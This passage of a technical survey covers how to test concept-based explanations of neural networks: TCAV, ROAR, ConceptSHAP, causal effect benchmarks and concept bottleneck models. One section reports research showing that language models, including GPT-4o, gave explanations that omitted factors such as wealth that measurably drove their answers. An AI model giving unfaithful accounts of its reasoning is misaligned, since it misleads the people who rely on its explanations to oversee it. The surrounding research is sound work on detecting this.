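| 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, −4 | 4/5 = 0.8 | −0.79 |

The effect in the second row is a hundred times larger than in the first, and in the third row the concept lowers the zebra score on average. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their score depends only on the sign and suggested that others could also use the size. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that reports the average derivative.

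Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. This test rejected "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras at one layer.

They also checked TCAV on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions printed on them. They trained four networks with captions of varying reliability, then used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to estimate how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. By contrast, 50 people who saw heat maps for two of the networks correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

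A derivative describes only tiny changes, so TCAV can miss concepts that matter in combination. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives XOR as an example. For two concepts a and b, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, XOR equals a + b − 2ab, so its derivative with respect to a is 1 − 2b. Among inputs with an output of 1, this derivative is +1 when b is absent and −1 when b is present. If both cases are equally common, a has a TCAV score of 0.5, so the significance test would reject a, even though adding or removing it always flips the output.

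If most of the striped examples are also black and white, the direction for "striped" will partly represent "black and white". Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, studied this entanglement of correlated concepts with synthetic pictures in which red shapes were increasingly likely to be triangles. The direction can also depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures, and directions from different layers may have different effects. All three problems can change TCAV scores. Nicolson recommends computing directions at several layers, checking how similar the directions for related concepts are, and visualising which parts of the picture they depend on.

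### Removing and adding concepts

Removal tests use larger changes than a derivative does. Researchers rank the concepts by claimed importance, delete them one at a time from the top, and record the output after each deletion. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. In the reverse test, called insertion, they start with every concept absent and add them in the same order. The output should then rise quickly if the ranking is right. Researchers can edit the input, for example by painting over the snow, or the activations. To delete a concept with direction v (scaled to length 1) from activations h, they can replace h with h − (h · v)v, which has no component along v.

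Suppose a classifier's score for "wolf" is 0.1 plus 0.5 for snow, 0.2 for forest and 0.1 for grey fur.

| Claimed order | Output as concepts are deleted | Output as concepts are added |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, forest, fur | 0.9 → 0.4 → 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 → 0.8 → 0.9 |
| Fur, forest, snow | 0.9 → 0.8 → 0.6 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.2 → 0.4 → 0.9 |

Both tests favour the correct order here because the contributions add up. They can fail if either snow or forest alone is enough for the prediction. This kind of redundancy also makes sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree. Correlated concepts interfere too, because deleting an entangled direction for "snow" also removes part of "white".

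Even when concepts are independent, removing one may produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The output may then fall because the model can't handle unfamiliar inputs, whether or not it relied on what the researchers removed. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on similarly altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs therefore remained, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

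### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It evaluates feature attributions, which rank pixels rather than concepts, but it addresses the same problem. Researchers delete the top-ranked pixels from every training and test picture, train a network from scratch on the altered training pictures, and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each ranking and level of deletion, since training does not always produce the same network.

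They first tried the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. The worst possible ranking put the 12 uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these inputs were deleted, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 were deleted.

In ROAR tests on three large collections of photographs, the basic attribution methods did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single estimate, yet it was the only method that significantly helped people on two of the three tasks that Colin and colleagues tested. The two studies used different networks and pictures, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a ROAR score as a measure of usefulness to people.

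One objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one researchers want to explain. If the original classifier relied on snow but wolves also tend to stand in forests, the retrained classifier can use the forest and stay accurate. ROAR would then count against an explanation that correctly identified the snow. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may hold steady because the deleted pixels were redundant, and they delete different fractions of the pixels to look for a sudden drop. They regard a drop in accuracy as much stronger evidence, because it probably means the deleted pixels were informative to the original model.

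Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, challenge that inference too. They blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. But it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing method did so in 74. ROAD, a variant that removes the pixels differently, had the same bias, with the two smoothing methods improving its result in 78 and 76 comparisons.

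They think this happens because ROAR rewards deleting solid patches. On photographs of birds, they compared two ways of deleting pixels that didn't depend on any model. A retrained network was still 71% accurate after they removed a random half of the pixels, but only 28% accurate after they removed one random rectangle covering half the picture. When scattered pixels are removed, their neighbours still hold much the same information, whereas a rectangle can hide the bird's whole head.

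Song and colleagues also prove that a map's score can improve while the map loses all its information about the model. Suppose an input consists of two coin flips and the correct label is always the result of the first. A map that ranks the first flip highest for every model gives no information about which flip a particular model uses. But deleting the first flip removes all information about the label, so this map gets the best possible score. A map that correctly shows that a model relies on the second flip scores worse.

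Averaging neighbouring pixels can cancel noise and make existing information easier to use, so a better score after blurring does not by itself prove that ROAR is wrong. The random rectangles are stronger evidence against ROAR because they contained no information about a model. Researchers who use ROAR to compare attribution methods therefore need controls whose deleted areas have similar shapes.

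### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, propose training the original model to cope with removal, so that no second model is necessary. They call an importance score faithful only if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the score predicts how much an intervention changes the output, to within a stated tolerance ξ. If Δ is the observed change and Δ̂ is the change the score implies, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
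- **Validity:** the model's training included interventions of that kind, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

For example, researchers might use an attribution to predict that removing a word will lower the output by 2.0, and then measure a drop of 1.9. The difference is within a tolerance of 0.2, so the result satisfies agreement. But if they removed the word by replacing it with a blank that never occurred in training, the drop may only reflect how the model responds to an unfamiliar input, and the test fails on validity.

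The language model Steerling-8B trains on text in which a mask token hides some of the words, so input with masked words resembles its training data. Its score for each possible next word is a sum of contributions from named concepts plus a remainder, so removing a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly that amount.

The proposal makes the test conditions explicit, but few existing models meet them, so it is little help for auditing a model trained in the ordinary way. Validity is also harder to guarantee when several concepts are edited at once. Madsen and colleagues keep edits to a concept within the range observed in training or use sampled values, but values that are normal separately may be very unusual together. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tests methods of altering inputs on two artificial features with a correlation of 0.95. If one feature is one standard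 deviation above its average and the other is one below, each value is ordinary, but the gap between them is more than six standard deviations from its usual value. The same paper distinguishes unusual inputs from impossible ones, since a rare combination may still occur in the world.

Both conditions can also hold when the concept's label is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also encodes gender. In this form of leakage, the score can exactly predict the effect of changing the variable while the reader misunderstands what changed.

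### Whether a list of concepts is complete

A list of ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still omit most of what a model relies on. Yeh and colleagues therefore proposed a score for the whole list. They first calculate how strongly each part of the input matches each concept. They then train a readout g, a small network that converts these concept scores back into activations, and pass the result through the rest of the original model. The completeness score is

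η = (accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing).

If the model is right 90% of the time, the readout from the concepts is right 80% of the time, and guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time, then

η = (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.875.

Unlike TCAV, this measure can detect concepts that matter only in combination. If a model computes the XOR of several independent yes-or-no concepts, the full list of concepts scores 1, but a list with one missing scores 0 because the remaining concepts don't help predict the model's output.

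Accuracy here means agreement with the correct labels rather than with the model's answers. In the example above, the readout and the model could agree on as few as 70% of inputs if they made their errors on different ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) interprets the score as how well someone could work out the model's prediction from the concepts. For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, this is how often the best guess from the concept matches the prediction. A concept that only accompanies the real cause can therefore score well. For example, if everyone in the snowy photographs wears gloves, "gloves" will be as complete as "snow".

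A powerful readout can also predict accurately from concepts that explain nothing. Suppose one concept score is a random coin flip and another is that flip XOR the presence of snow. Neither score alone gives any information about snow, but a readout that learns XOR can recover it perfectly from both. Yeh and colleagues used a readout with 500 hidden units, large enough to learn many such combinations. They kept the rest of the original model fixed so that the resulting score would depend on that model rather than on a new classifier. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because the readout can still learn to produce activations that lead to the right class. Comparing the result with those from a simpler readout and from the same readout applied to random directions would show how much of the accuracy came from the readout.

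To divide the credit among concepts, Yeh and colleagues introduced ConceptSHAP, which applies Shapley values to completeness. For a list of m concepts, the importance of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] · [η(S with i added) − η(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other concepts, and |S| is the number of concepts in it. As in the lending example, this is the average gain from adding concept i over every possible order. The values add up to the completeness of the full list. But they depend on what else is on it. If "snow" and "white ground" each have a completeness of 0.875 alone and also together, each receives about 0.44. Adding the equally redundant concept "winter" lowers all three to about 0.29, although nothing about the model has changed.

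Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a classifier of film reviews, with a combined completeness of 0.97. They also added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. Before the additions, the classifier's average output was 0.516, where higher values are more positive.

| Frequent words in the concept | ConceptSHAP | Average output after adding its phrases |
|---|---|---|
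| worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| like, love, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| excellent, perfect, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Inserting the concept with the highest ConceptSHAP value changed the output by 0.152, while inserting the one containing "worst" and "awful" changed it by 0.413. Yeh and colleagues suggest that words such as "not" help the classifier recognise mildly negative reviews, which contain few outright insults. If so, the two results can differ without either being wrong, because ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept adds to accuracy over a whole collection, while insertion measures how far adding a large amount of it moves the output.

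### The choice of examples and concepts

All of these measures need a set of concepts, and many take them from labelled example pictures. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues showed that the choice of pictures can change the explanation. They explained a classifier that sorts scenes into 365 kinds, using two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal. Their simplest method fits a weighted sum of the labelled concepts to the classifier's answers, and the concepts with the largest weights often differed between the two collections.

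| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Conference room | swivel chair, table, microphone, chair, document | bench, napkin, plate, candle, table |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

They found similar differences with NetDissect, a method that labels single neurons. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For TCAV, they compared the directions from the two collections for each of 32 concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was below 0.1, although the directions from both collections did well at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

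Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in what they contain. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. The researchers recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data, but note that few collections have the necessary labels.

They also questioned whether the network could have used the concepts at all. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" assumes that the network can recognise a toilet and a shower more easily than a bathroom. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a network's features. They measured success by normalised average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above those without it, and which can be compared fairly between rare and common concepts. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were supposed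 to explain. On a set of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

The same pattern appeared within single explanations. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five main concepts in its explanation ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". In all ten scenes the researchers examined, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. They argue that a correct explanation can use only concepts that are easy to learn. That may be too strict, because a network might combine several weak cues that a linear classifier can't reliably detect individually. But the results make it hard to believe that the classifier first identifies each named object and then infers the scene.

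Finally, they tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people online and showed each person ten pictures, along with either 8, 16 or 32 concepts or a set of example pictures. Participants with concepts marked which ones were present, and the screen showed a score for each of four scenes based on their marks. The participants then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted.

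| Explanation | Median time per picture | Present concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, accuracy is how often the scene that scored highest based on a participant's marks matched the model's answer. The researchers used only pictures where correct marks would produce that answer, so the errors came from people failing to recognise concepts. Longer lists took more time without improving predictions, and even with the short list, predictions were barely more accurate than with the example pictures.

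When participants could trade simplicity against correctness, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 concepts is the upper limit. Existing methods used between 112 and 1,197. The limit is based mainly on these preferences, since nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts and accuracy barely changed between 8 and 32. The participants knew little about machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. The researchers also tested each explanation method on only one kind of task.

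### Importance scores and causal effects

People who ask whether a concept matters usually want to know how the output would change if the concept were different. Researchers can measure this by comparing the model's output on two versions of an input:

causal concept effect = f(input with the concept changed) − f(original input).

If a model gives a job application a 0.70 chance of being "qualified" and the same application with less work experience a 0.55 chance, the effect of reducing the experience is −0.15. Averaging this effect over many inputs gives the effect for the model as a whole. Producing the second version of each input is difficult. CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark, had people rewrite short restaurant reviews.

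Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, generated both versions of each text from explicit causal rules. Their three datasets contain job applicants' personal statements, interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work, and forum posts describing symptoms of disease. Each dataset has at least eight concepts and rules for how they affect one another. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote each text of about 300 words from the concept values, a template and some facts about the author. To change a concept, the researchers gave it a new value, let the rules update any concepts that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and author. They turned off randomness in the writing so that chance differences in wording would not affect the comparison.

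They then tested explanation methods on five language models, comparing each method's estimated effects with the measured effects. The error distance is 0 for a perfect estimate. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two changes affects an output more, so guessing would give about 0.5. The table shows averages across models and datasets.

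| Method of estimating the effect | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text with the changed concept, using a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Find a text with a similar general meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Ask a language model to edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
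| Erase the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Erasing a concept from the activations predicted the order of the effects no better than guessing, though this was tested only on the disease dataset and on models whose activations the researchers could access. Toker and colleagues also tested ConceptSHAP with TCAV directions as a way to rank concepts for a whole model. In each of the two cases they list, it identified only one of the three most important concepts. For one model that diagnosed diseases, the measured effects were largest for sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness, but the method chose dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness.

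The results also depend on the choice of reference. Edits by a language model estimated effects best on CEBaB, but did worse than every form of matching on *LIBERTy*. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human edits that CEBaB treats as correct. *LIBERTy* may instead be biased toward matching, because matching draws on texts from the same artificial process that produces the reference answers. Its measured effects are exact for that process, but real applications and medical posts may follow different rules.

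Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used causal effects to test the reasons that language models give for their answers. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and wrote versions of the question with one concept removed or swapped and everything else the same. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version from three models and measured how far each change shifted the distribution of answers. They also counted how often the models' explanations cited the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it.

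One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked who was incompetent. Each cell below gives the measured effect, followed by the share of explanations that cited the concept.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
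| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 |

GPT-4o almost always answered that the question could not be decided, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help. Wealth had evidently contributed to the model's refusal to choose, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training.

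On 30 questions about social bias, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. These scores are too uncertain to rank the models reliably (the range for GPT-3.5 on social bias was 0.42 to 1.00). A higher score also doesn't mean the remaining errors are less harmful. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the bias questions, but its explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the influence of safety training.

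Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. If an application includes both a name and a pronoun, for instance, a model can still infer the applicant's gender from one when the other is removed, so each will seem unimportant. They suggest changing several concepts together. The two studies also measure different effects. In the *LIBERTy* job applications, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, because the causal rules link them. Matton and colleagues would change only the gender. If a model judged applicants only by education and experience, gender would have an effect in *LIBERTy* but none by Matton and colleagues' method.

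## Checking that a model uses the concepts built into it

Researchers have to estimate how much each concept matters to an ordinary model's answer. This seems unnecessary for a concept bottleneck model, which computes its answer from named concepts.

In the design Koh and colleagues published in 2020, a concept predictor g turns the input x into a list of scores between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 for "snowy background". A label predictor f then turns the scores into an answer, so y = f(g(x)). Usually f is a weighted sum. If the score for "wolf" is 3 × snow − 2 × collar, a photograph with a snow score of 0.9 and a collar score of 0.1 gets 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5, and anyone can see that the snow decided the answer. A user who notices that the white ground is really sand can change the snow score to 0 and watch the answer change. Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention.

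Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, list three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independently:** g learns from labelled concepts, and f learns from the correct concept labels.
- **Sequentially:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores.
- **Jointly:** both learn at once, so mistakes in the final answer also change how g scores the concepts.

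The weights show how much each score matters to the answer, but not whether the score represents the concept it is named after.

### Information hidden in the scores

Suppose all wolves and all huskies have upright ears, so the concept "upright ears" cannot separate them. A jointly trained model could still give wolves a score of 0.9 and huskies 0.8. Both scores mean "yes", but the label predictor can use a threshold of 0.85 to tell the animals apart, which is a form of leakage.

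Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a measure called concepts-task leakage:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

Here c is the correct concept label, ĉ is the model's score and y is the class. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. In the example, the correct label reveals nothing about the animal and the score reveals everything, so CTL is 1. Rounding the scores to yes or no brings it down to 0. A companion measure compares pairs of concepts. As *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines it,

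ICL = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √[H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)]),

which is above 0 when two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the correct labels do.

These measures test concepts one or two at a time, so they can miss information spread over many scores. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, report a case where the total amount of such information must be large. The PartImageNet dataset has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them parts such as "fish tail". A classifier given the correct yes/no labels for these parts is right about 12% of the time, and three models that pass on only yes/no values reached 9–10%. A standard concept bottleneck model with soft scores (any value between 0 and 1) was right 71% of the time, and 99% of its concept predictions were correct. Alshami and colleagues suggest that such high concept accuracy limits leakage, but most of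 the soft model's success must have come from something other than the 40 yes/no facts.

### Meaningless concepts

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many recent models start from a list of words instead. A vision-language model, trained to match pictures with text, scores how well each word fits each picture. One way to check whether a model uses the concepts on its list is to replace them with nonsense and see whether accuracy falls. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy stayed above 85% with random strings such as "yeoxs" and with vocabulary from Roman law.

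This is called the linearity problem. If h is the network's list of activations and both parts of the model are linear, the concept scores are W_c h and the answer is W_f W_c h. The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, so the whole model is an ordinary linear classifier. For example, suppose a network has two activations, and the scores for the concepts "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud" are h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. Half the sum of the scores is h₁ and half the difference is h₂, so the label predictor can recover both activations. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a more general result: if a linear classifier can separate the classes using the activations, one can very probably also separate them using random concepts, provided the number of concepts grows in proportion to the number of activations.

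Tapli and colleagues' repair puts a non-linear step, which sets negative values to zero, inside the concept predictor. Replacing relevant concepts with nonsense then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, and they conclude that the change forces predictions to pass through the concepts. However, the repaired model reached 85.5% with relevant concepts, so it was still right about 60% of the time with nonsense, compared with 1% for guessing. The concept predictor learns to imitate the vision-language model's scores, which vary from picture to picture even for a meaningless string. The repair therefore makes accuracy sensitive to the choice of concepts, but high accuracy still doesn't prove that the model uses their meaning.

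The repaired model is also less accurate than a linear classifier without concepts. The classifier reached 91.3%, while the repaired model reached 82.3%, or 85.5% when it also learned to imitate the classifier's outputs. Tapli and colleagues say that researchers still need to test this second version for leakage.

A related test keeps the concept names but shuffles their labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives each training picture the concept labels of another picture chosen at random, then retrains the model from scratch. The labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but carry no information about the picture or its class. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The paper's own model passed, but a widely used design that needs no concept labels leaked a lot of class information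 through its soft scores.

### Where accuracy on bird photographs comes from

The most common check is concept accuracy, or how often the predicted concepts match the labels. Researchers usually measure it on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models, 72 of which used it.

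In the standard version of CUB, a majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same labels for 112 concepts. A model can therefore achieve perfect concept accuracy by identifying the species and outputting its labels, without detecting any of the concepts individually. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with those that annotators gave to the individual photographs. The two sets agreed on about 82% of labels, and on 84% when the annotators were certain. A model that reported only what an annotator could see would thus score about 82%. Standard models score about 95%, which is possible only if they predict features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

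Next, Saralajew and colleagues measured how accurately a classifier could identify species from the concepts alone. Given the annotators' labels for each photograph, the best classifier correctly identified the species 37.5% of the time, while published models exceed 70%. The gap leaves much of the published models' accuracy unexplained, although 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, because each photograph had only one annotator and yes/no labels discard differences of degree.

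To find its source, they froze trained models and fitted new linear classifiers to predict the species, first from the concept scores and then from those scores rounded to yes or no. They tested a standard model and a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept with both a score and a list of numbers, and predicts the species from the lists. All figures are percentages of species identified correctly.

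| Training labels | Model | Model's own answer | From concept scores | From yes/no scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list per species | Standard | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| One list per species | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Separate for each photograph | Standard | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Separate for each photograph | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

With separate labels, the CEM's answers were 15 percentage points more accurate than its visible scores could explain. A classifier fitted to its hidden lists of numbers reached 68.6% accuracy, recovering the difference.

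Researchers usually test for information hidden in soft scores by rounding the scores to yes or no. This removes the information carried by a score's exact size, but it can't show whether the model based a "yes" on the right feature. Models trained on one list per species lose less than a point of accuracy after rounding, so they appear to pass the test. But because each species has its own list, the yes/no answers can still identify the species.

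Saralajew and colleagues therefore varied how much of the picture the network could use for each concept score. When it saw the whole picture, a classifier identified the species from the concept scores 72% of the time. This fell to 43% when each score came from a patch 33 pixels wide, 32% with 17 pixels and 16% with 9. Most of the information about species had evidently come from outside the local patch. Joint training with the 33-pixel patches raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

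They point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the annotated concepts support. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because the 43% comes from a model trained on one list per species and the 37.5% comes from separate labels. The same model reached only 25% when trained on separate labels. They also acknowledge that switching to a patch-based network may change more than the patch size.

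### Evidence in the right part of the picture

A person who reads "yellow wing" expects the model to have looked at the wing. The simplest test of this is the pointing game, which Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, define as the share of pictures in which the most highlighted pixel falls inside the correct region. (Researchers could also compare the model's weights with a human ranking of the concepts, but a match would be evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.)

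Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the image patch that produced each concept score was close to the relevant part of the bird. In a model trained on one list of concepts per species, the patch was close for 80% of head concepts, 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model was predicting body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the best clue to the species. When the model was trained on separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 59%, 46% and 8%.

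They also blurred the relevant part and measured how far the concept score fell. The CEM's scores fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the CEM's answer in 19% of cases, and someone watching the concept scores would have seen almost nothing to explain why.

*CBM-Bench* measures location with heat maps, using the energy pointing game:

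EPG = highlighting inside the correct region / all highlighting in the picture.

EPG is the share of a heat map's highlighting that falls on the labelled part. If 30 of 100 units of highlighting fall on the wing, EPG for a wing concept is 0.3. Six models scored between 0.05 and 0.10 on Pascal-Part, which contains photographs with labelled parts of objects. The labelled parts cover roughly 5% of a picture on average, so a heat map spread evenly over the picture would score about 0.05, the same as the weakest results.

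Alshami and colleagues computed the scores with three heat-map methods and checked whether the methods ranked the six models in the same order. The table gives the correlation between each pair of rankings.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient | Guided Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| PartImageNet | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
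| Pascal-Part | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.26 |

With only six models, every correlation except the one of 0.94 could be due to chance. So which model appears to use the right part of the input can depend on the choice of heat map.

The models also did poorly on a test that doesn't use heat maps. In synthetic bird pictures where one feature had been replaced with another, the six models detected the new feature in only 28–34% of pictures and still predicted the old one in 39–50%.

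Other measures in *CBM-Bench* agree better. Models that pass on only yes/no values leaked almost nothing by the CTL measure. They also had higher purity, meaning each true concept corresponded clearly to one predicted concept. Deleting their most useful concepts generally lowered accuracy quickly, whereas deletion affected the CEM least on all three datasets.

Alshami and colleagues compared their measures with human judgement only for whether a concept that a model discovered by itself mixes several meanings. Forty-five people rated 60 such concepts. Their ratings correlated at 0.51 with a new score that groups the highlighted regions by visual similarity, and at 0.18 with an older score based on a language model's descriptions. They call both correlations statistically significant, but the reported p-values don't fit the correlations, since the weaker correlation has the smaller p-value.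 With 60 concepts, a correlation of 0.18 could easily be due to chance.

### Correcting concepts by hand

If a model uses its concepts as intended, correcting wrong concept scores should make its answers more accurate. On real data, a disappointing result could come from the model or from the labels. To separate these causes, Skirzyński and colleagues used pictures of invented robots, which belong to one of two types according to a known rule about their body parts. An ordinary network without concepts classified 88% of the test robots correctly. The table shows the accuracy of the basic concept bottleneck design with five sets of concepts.

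| Concept set | Before corrections | After correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| The parts used in the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Parts an annotator would list from the training pictures | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by a vision-language model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen by a vision-language model | 74.2% | 68.4% |

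The second row shows a fault in the data. The training pictures covered six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model was right on only 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest, because corrections can't supply a concept that isn't on the list. With the complete set, the figures were 91% and 93%.

Three more elaborate designs, which let extra information from the picture reach the answer, also did not beat the ordinary network when the list of concepts was incomplete. One of them used the same encoding of the picture for concepts and answers, and learning the incomplete list had damaged that encoding. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained this design without the concept labels, it became 8 points more accurate.

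In the last three rows, giving the model correct information made it less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each score with the model's own yes/no answer, so that 0.8 became 1 and 0.3 became 0. This corrects no errors, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models relied on the exact scores, which any intervention erases. The same drop occurred on two real datasets.

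The benefit also depends on who makes the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the robots' concepts correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The gap arose because the language model made most of its mistakes on whether the robot had knees, the concept that needed correcting most often.

In a second benchmark, models check Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 are true, so small errors add up. If a model gets each concept right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it makes at least one error on 24% of boards. At 97%, it does so on 56%. In the experiment, blurrier pictures lowered accuracy on each concept by only a few percentage points, but the share of boards the basic model could classify by itself while staying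 99% accurate fell from 80% to 59%. An ordinary network could classify only 3% at the same accuracy, even with the clearer pictures, so the concepts still helped a great deal.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Lists of concepts for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, so a model that used only the listed concepts would often be too inaccurate to deploy. The evidence that leakage makes models less interpretable is also often inconclusive. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes a training objective that encourages benign leakage.

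The PartImageNet result supports the first point, since few people would want a classifier that is right 10% of the time. The robot results show that the condition about corrections matters. The models with automatically chosen concepts were right more than 70% of the time before corrections, so their leakage might have looked benign until someone tried to correct them.

Even benign leakage lets unnamed information contribute to an answer. The list of concepts is then an incomplete explanation, so nobody can use it to show that the model ignored something. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be necessary, but want researchers to identify where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

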